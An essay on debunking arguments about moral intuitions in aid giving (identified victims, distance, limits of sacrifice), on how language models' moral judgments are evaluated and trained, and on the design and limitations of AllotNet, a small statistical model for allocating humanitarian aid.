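In *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul*, Greene imagines a friend, Alice, who explains her opinions of her dates by citing their wit, charm or kindness. Then you notice that she has liked everyone over six feet four inches and nobody shorter. Alice may be sincere, but you would stop relying on her to tell you who is kind.

A debunking argument about aid has the same structure:

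1. People judge that one victim has a stronger claim than another because of some feature, such as a photograph.
2. That feature has no moral importance.
3. Their judgment is therefore no evidence that the claims differ.

The claims might still differ for some other reason. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* compares unreliable moral judgments to faulty scientific instruments. An unreliable judgment can still be correct, just as a broken thermometer can happen to show the right temperature.

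Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, applies this reasoning to a pair of cases about a runaway trolley that will kill five people. Most people would throw a switch to send the trolley onto a track where it kills one person instead, but most would not push a large stranger off a bridge to stop it. Singer explains the difference by evolution. Our ancestors lived in small groups, where violence meant hitting, pushing or strangling, so we developed strong emotional reactions to this kind of violence. Railway switches are too recent for us to have evolved a similar reaction to using them. He thinks it doesn't matter morally whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago.

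Singer also questions *reflective equilibrium*, John Rawls's method of adjusting moral principles and considered judgments until they fit together. He sees little point in building a theory to match reactions that evolved for a different way of life. He has no objection to the method if it allows us to reject all our ordinary judgments, but he thinks it then has almost no content. He keeps the judgment that five deaths are worse than one, which he considers closer to a rational insight than to an evolved reaction.

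Greene extended the argument to aid. Our ancestors faced emergencies like a child drowning in front of them, but they could never save anonymous strangers far away at a modest cost. He therefore expects the drowning child to arouse strong feelings and a charity appeal to arouse weak ones. He explains the preference for identified victims in the same way, citing Small and Loewenstein's game with numbered cards. He calls the players' behavior absurd, because having already drawn someone's number is no rational basis for giving that person more. He thinks philosophers who justify such reactions by appealing to rights and duties are mostly rationalizing.

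### The premise that no brain scan can supply

Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, replied that these arguments face a dilemma. They might rest on the emotional or evolved origin of a judgment, but emotions may help us recognize what matters, and Berker finds it hard to believe that evolution shaped only the judgments that Singer and Greene reject. Or they might rest on the claim that people are responding to something morally irrelevant, which is itself a moral judgment that brain scans can't establish. Berker says Greene's argument is just as plausible without the word "emotional".

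Singer and Greene accept that their argument needs a moral premise, and Singer writes that Greene's data alone cannot prove any moral view right or wrong. But their opponents can supply a premise too. Someone who rejects adding up benefits across people can say that judgments favoring the largest total ignore something that matters, the separateness of persons.

Most people would agree that a victim's name is irrelevant to the strength of her claim to aid. Distance is more controversial. Kamm has defended its importance, and simply assuming she is wrong gives her no reason to change her mind. Even the importance of numbers is disputed, since Taurek denies that five deaths give us more reason to act than one.

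Berker's criticism applies more to brain scans than to experiments that identify what people are responding to. Identifying this requires a record of people's judgments, which Nagel and Waldmann's experiments provide for distance. They suggest that people respond to how directly they learn of someone's need rather than to physical distance. Someone who wants to debunk these judgments would therefore have to argue that directness doesn't matter. Berker warns that once we know what a judgment really responds to, it may no longer seem obviously irrelevant. For example, a direct report may deserve more weight if it is more reliable.

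### Weak effects make weak debunking arguments

A debunking argument depends on the empirical claim that people respond to a particular feature, so it loses its force if the effect does not replicate. Greene relied on Small and Loewenstein's two experiments. In Maier and colleagues' larger replication of a related study, identifying the victim had almost no effect. If a photograph barely changes what people give, we can't dismiss a donor's belief that she ought to help a particular child by attributing it to the photograph.

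The failed replications also don't support the view that identified victims have stronger claims. Anyone who holds that view still needs a reason for it, and can no longer cite a widespread reaction as evidence.

What people give also differs from what they think they owe. The participants in Small and Loewenstein's experiments gave money, but nobody asked them whether one recipient had a stronger claim. Greene expects that most people, if pressed, would say they had a duty to help someone like Jessica McClure but no comparable duty to the many others whom the same money could save. But a donor who gives Rokia more because her story moved him might still believe that every hungry child has an equal claim, and then there would be no judgment of unequal claims to debunk.

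Some of the evidence about reasoning is also disputed. Greene and his colleagues reported that people took longer to approve of acts like pushing the stranger than to reject them, and Singer took this as a sign that reasoning can overcome an emotional response. But Berker cites a 2009 reanalysis by McGuire, Langdon, Coltheart and Mackenzie, which he says established that the same data contradicted Greene's prediction. Greene replied in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction* (2009). In another experiment, Greene's team gave people a distracting task, which slowed their approval of harmful acts that saved more lives. The theory also predicted that approval would become less common, but it did not.

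Scope insensitivity is a better target for debunking because the evidence for it is stronger. However, the bird survey supports a debunking argument only if people were reporting how much they valued the birds, not just naming a polite contribution.

### Kagan and the limits of sacrifice

Debunking arguments also bear on how much morality can demand. Most people accept a *moderate morality*, which requires us to help others when the sacrifice is small but lets us refuse when it is large. In *The Limits of Morality* (1989), the philosopher Shelly Kagan argued that moderates cannot justify this limit. He held instead that we must do whatever can be expected to do the most good, as long as we violate no other moral prohibition.

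Kagan's challenge to moderates begins with their belief that a man must ruin his shoes to save a child. This belief commits them to accepting that the good of saving her is a reason to act, and that reason is just as strong when the rescue would cost him his savings. Moderates therefore have to explain why he may refuse in that case, and they usually point to how much he would lose.

Kagan thinks this explanation would justify too much. If the man may let a child die to keep his savings, it is unclear why he may not also kill one to keep them. Moderates reply that doing harm is worse than allowing it, but Kagan argues that this distinction also lacks a foundation. Moderates also consider it admirable for the man to give up his savings, which would seem to be a mistake if his loss outweighs the child's life from his point of view.

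A moderate can answer that some reasons permit an act without requiring it. The man's attachment to his savings may permit him to keep them, even though he is also free to give them away. Woollard's argument about what belongs to the helper gives another reason for the limit. Moderates can also say they are more certain that some limit exists than of any premise in Kagan's argument.

That certainty should carry weight only if the judgment behind it is reliable. The judgment seems to respond to how much the giver would lose, which is relevant. But the people making it are often the ones who would have to give, so they have an interest in a low limit on what they must give. We should trust the judgment more if people who might need the help agreed with it, and less if they set the limit much higher.

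None of the three patterns gives moderates the limit on sacrifice they need, because how much someone must give is a separate question from how she should divide it. Suppose a bus driver decides that she has to give away $1,200 a year and no more. She can still treat a family in her town and a family in Chad as having equal claims, ignore which of them sent a photograph, and choose whichever program saves more lives. Someone else could reject any limit on sacrifice but think that all her money must go to people nearby.

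The patterns would also limit the duty to give in the wrong places. If only nearby people had strong claims to aid, a person living beside a large refugee camp could still have to give everything she has. If only named people had strong claims, she could reduce her duties by throwing away letters asking for help before reading them. Psychic numbing would weaken each victim's claim as a disaster grew, even though the giver's income and each victim's loss stayed the same.

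Kagan uses vividness to argue for a more demanding morality. He thinks we know that distant people are suffering, but that this belief is usually pale, and that we would be more willing to make sacrifices if we grasped their suffering vividly. On this view, our strong response to one child may be accurate, and the mistake is our weak response to everyone else. Even if we show that the difference between the two responses is unjustified, we still don't know which one to change. The lesson in *Sympathy and callousness* made people more consistent mainly by lowering their gifts to Rokia, and Kagan would be unlikely to consider that an improvement.

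### A model is not a second witness

Suppose a survey finds that most people think a named child has a stronger claim to aid than an unnamed one, and a model trained on the survey responses gives the same answer. The model's answer adds nothing to the case for their view, because the model learned it from their responses.

We can put this in terms of probability. Let T be the claim that named children have stronger claims, H the survey answers and M the model's agreement. After seeing H, learning M multiplies the odds of T by

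P(M | T, H) / P(M | not T, H)

If the model's verdict depends only on the survey, the model is equally likely to agree whether T is true or false. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the odds that T is true stay the same. Agreement among ten models adds little if they all learned from mostly the same text.

A model's verdict can still help us predict what people think about cases nobody has asked them about. A model could also generate an argument that people have missed. We would then have to assess the argument on its merits, and the number of models that reach the same conclusion would matter as little as before.

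Researchers often score models by their agreement with people. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that tested models' moral competence. Of these, 52 compared models' verdicts with a reference standard, such as crowdworkers' answers, while 28 tested whether verdicts were consistent. Only ten assessed whether a verdict was reasonable even if it differed from the reference. Snoswell and colleagues object that reasonable people disagree on many moral questions, so there may be no single correct answer to use as the standard.

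Predicting verdicts is also different from reasoning well. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, point out that a system could predict people's answers to arithmetic problems perfectly by reproducing common errors, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller. They tested how well six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, identified and weighed the morally relevant features of a case. On 12 cases from published research, 590 people judged the models' answers to be as good as or better than those from members of the public, even though the researchers had picked the best human answer for each case. In a second experiment, with new cases that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant details, several of the models were significantly worse than people at finding what mattered. These models are now old, but a real application for aid is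 much more like the second set of cases than the first.

Even perfect agreement would not show what a model has learned. Suppose that in every training example the applicant with a name is also the hungrier one. A model that favors hunger and a model that favors names would both match every human verdict. To tell them apart, researchers need matched cases:

| Choice | Model that favors hunger | Model that favors names |
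|---|---|---|
| Named and hungrier, or unnamed and less hungry | Named | Named |
| Unnamed and hungrier, or named and less hungry | Unnamed | Named |
| Named or unnamed, equally hungry | No preference | Named |

One set of matched cases can't rule out every other cue. A model might be responding to the length of an application, for instance, so researchers would have to vary that separately.

### What to train a model on

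Developers who want a model to advise on aid can train it on people's initial judgments, their judgments after reflection, or the recommendations of a moral theory.

People's first verdicts are cheap to collect in large numbers and show what people think before anyone has influenced them. But a model trained on them will also learn mistakes that most people share. Averaging can create further problems when people have different situations in mind. Nowak (2026), in *AllotNet*, cites a finding that in that case standard preference learning ranks options by their *Borda count*, which is the number of alternatives each rater ranks below an option, added up over all raters.

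Suppose 60 raters are thinking of a village without a doctor, and rank a clinic first, school meals second and a well third. Another 40 are thinking of a town that already has a clinic, and rank meals first, the well second and another clinic last. With two points for each first place and one for each second, the clinic gets 120 points, school meals 140 and the well 40. A model without information about which place each rater had in mind would recommend school meals for the village, though everyone thinking of the village preferred a clinic. If the well had not been an option, the clinic would have won by 60 to 40.

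Developers could collect raters' verdicts after reflection by showing them both appeals side by side, explaining what the money would achieve, and presenting objections before letting them revise their answers. This might remove preferences that people don't endorse once they notice them. But it would take more time per rater, so developers could not collect as many judgments, and whoever chose the comparisons and objections would influence the results.

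Reflection can also leave a bad judgment in place. Singer describes research by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt in which people condemned a harmless act, withdrew each of their reasons, and still insisted that it was wrong. Conversely, a father who puts his daughter's operation before a stranger's may give up a sound judgment because he cannot state a principle that justifies it and feels he has lost the argument.

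A theory would make a model's recommendations more consistent and easier to criticize. For example, a developer could train a model to recommend whatever saves the most years of life per dollar, so that names and distance would matter only if they affected the result. But the developer would have to choose between theories that philosophers still dispute, and a mistake in the theory would affect every recommendation. A strictly impartial model would recommend that the father pay for the stranger's operation if that operation was slightly cheaper. If the theory had no limit on sacrifice, the model would recommend that the bus driver keep giving long after she had spent her $1,200.

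The loss of partiality would matter to the father, who is asking about his own savings, but not to an official dividing a public relief budget.

### AllotNet and the choice of what counts

AllotNet is a small statistical model of how people choose who gets humanitarian aid. It has 23,550 parameters and is not a language model. Nowak designed it to learn from Allot, an online study in six languages that gives participants 27 main dilemmas, each with too little money to help everyone. AllotNet combines learned weights with a decision about which features should count.

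AllotNet describes each option by 15 features and calculates a score:

u = g₁(x · B₁) + … + g₈(x · B₈) + a small correction

Here x is the list of features. Each B is a list of weights for one type of participant, and each g is the share of that type that the model assigns to the person choosing, based on details such as language and country. The higher an option's score, the more likely the person is to choose it. Seven features measure ethical criteria, five record which group of beneficiaries the option would help, and one measures how similar the beneficiary is to the participant. The last two mark options to split the money or refuse everyone.

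Real choices can't show whether such a model has recovered people's true weights, because nobody knows what those weights are. Nowak therefore simulated 5.6 million sessions with participants whose preferences he had set, including a tendency to favor their own group. AllotNet passed all 16 of his planned checks, though he acknowledges two were weaker than their titles suggest. The model has not yet learned from real participants, because Allot had responses from only 12 people when Nowak wrote the paper, and he set them all aside as test data.

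The simulation shows that AllotNet can recover preferences when people behave roughly as Nowak assumed. It can't show that those preferences are right, because it compares them with what the simulated people wanted, not with who should have received aid.

For decisions about real aid, Nowak's default is a "clean mode" that sets the weights on beneficiary groups and similarity to zero. He argues that a model should first be shown to detect favoritism, since otherwise nobody could tell whether the favoritism had been removed. But calling the use of these weights favoritism requires the kind of moral premise that Berker says no experiment can supply. Nowak seems to accept this about a similar choice, the default of leaving two of the seven criteria out of household assessments, which he calls "a programme ethics decision, not an engineering one".

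Clean mode may also miss some favoritism. AllotNet measures similarity from optional questions about identity, such as religion, ethnicity and citizenship, and gives a score of zero to anyone who doesn't answer. If people who skip the questions also favor their own group, the model may attribute part of that preference to one of the seven criteria, and clean mode would not remove it.

Every beneficiary in Allot has a name and a short history, so the study cannot compare identified victims with statistical ones. AllotNet could also overestimate how much participants care about hunger if the people with the least food have the saddest histories, because none of the 15 features measures how moving a history is. Allot presents some dilemmas in more than one way without changing the numbers, which could help researchers detect such an error.

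The clearest problem with numbers comes from the design, not the participants. To plan a budget, AllotNet scores how much of a household's need each aid package would meet, then ranks packages by score per dollar. The score doesn't depend on household size. Suppose a household of two adults and one of eight each lack half of what they need. Under Nowak's formula, needs grow with household size to the power 0.85, so the larger household's package costs about 3.2 times as much, before administrative costs. Both packages get the same score, so the planner ranks the smaller household first because its package is cheaper. If the score counted people, the larger household would come first, because its package would help four times as many people for about 3.2 times the cost.

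Nowak acknowledges this limitation. AllotNet only builds a queue for a person to review and cannot reject anyone. But a reviewer who doesn't know how the score works might assume that a large family is low on the list because it needs less. Outsiders also can't yet judge whether the seven criteria are the right ones, because Nowak is withholding the names of the criteria until August 2030 so that future participants don't learn how Allot scores their choices.
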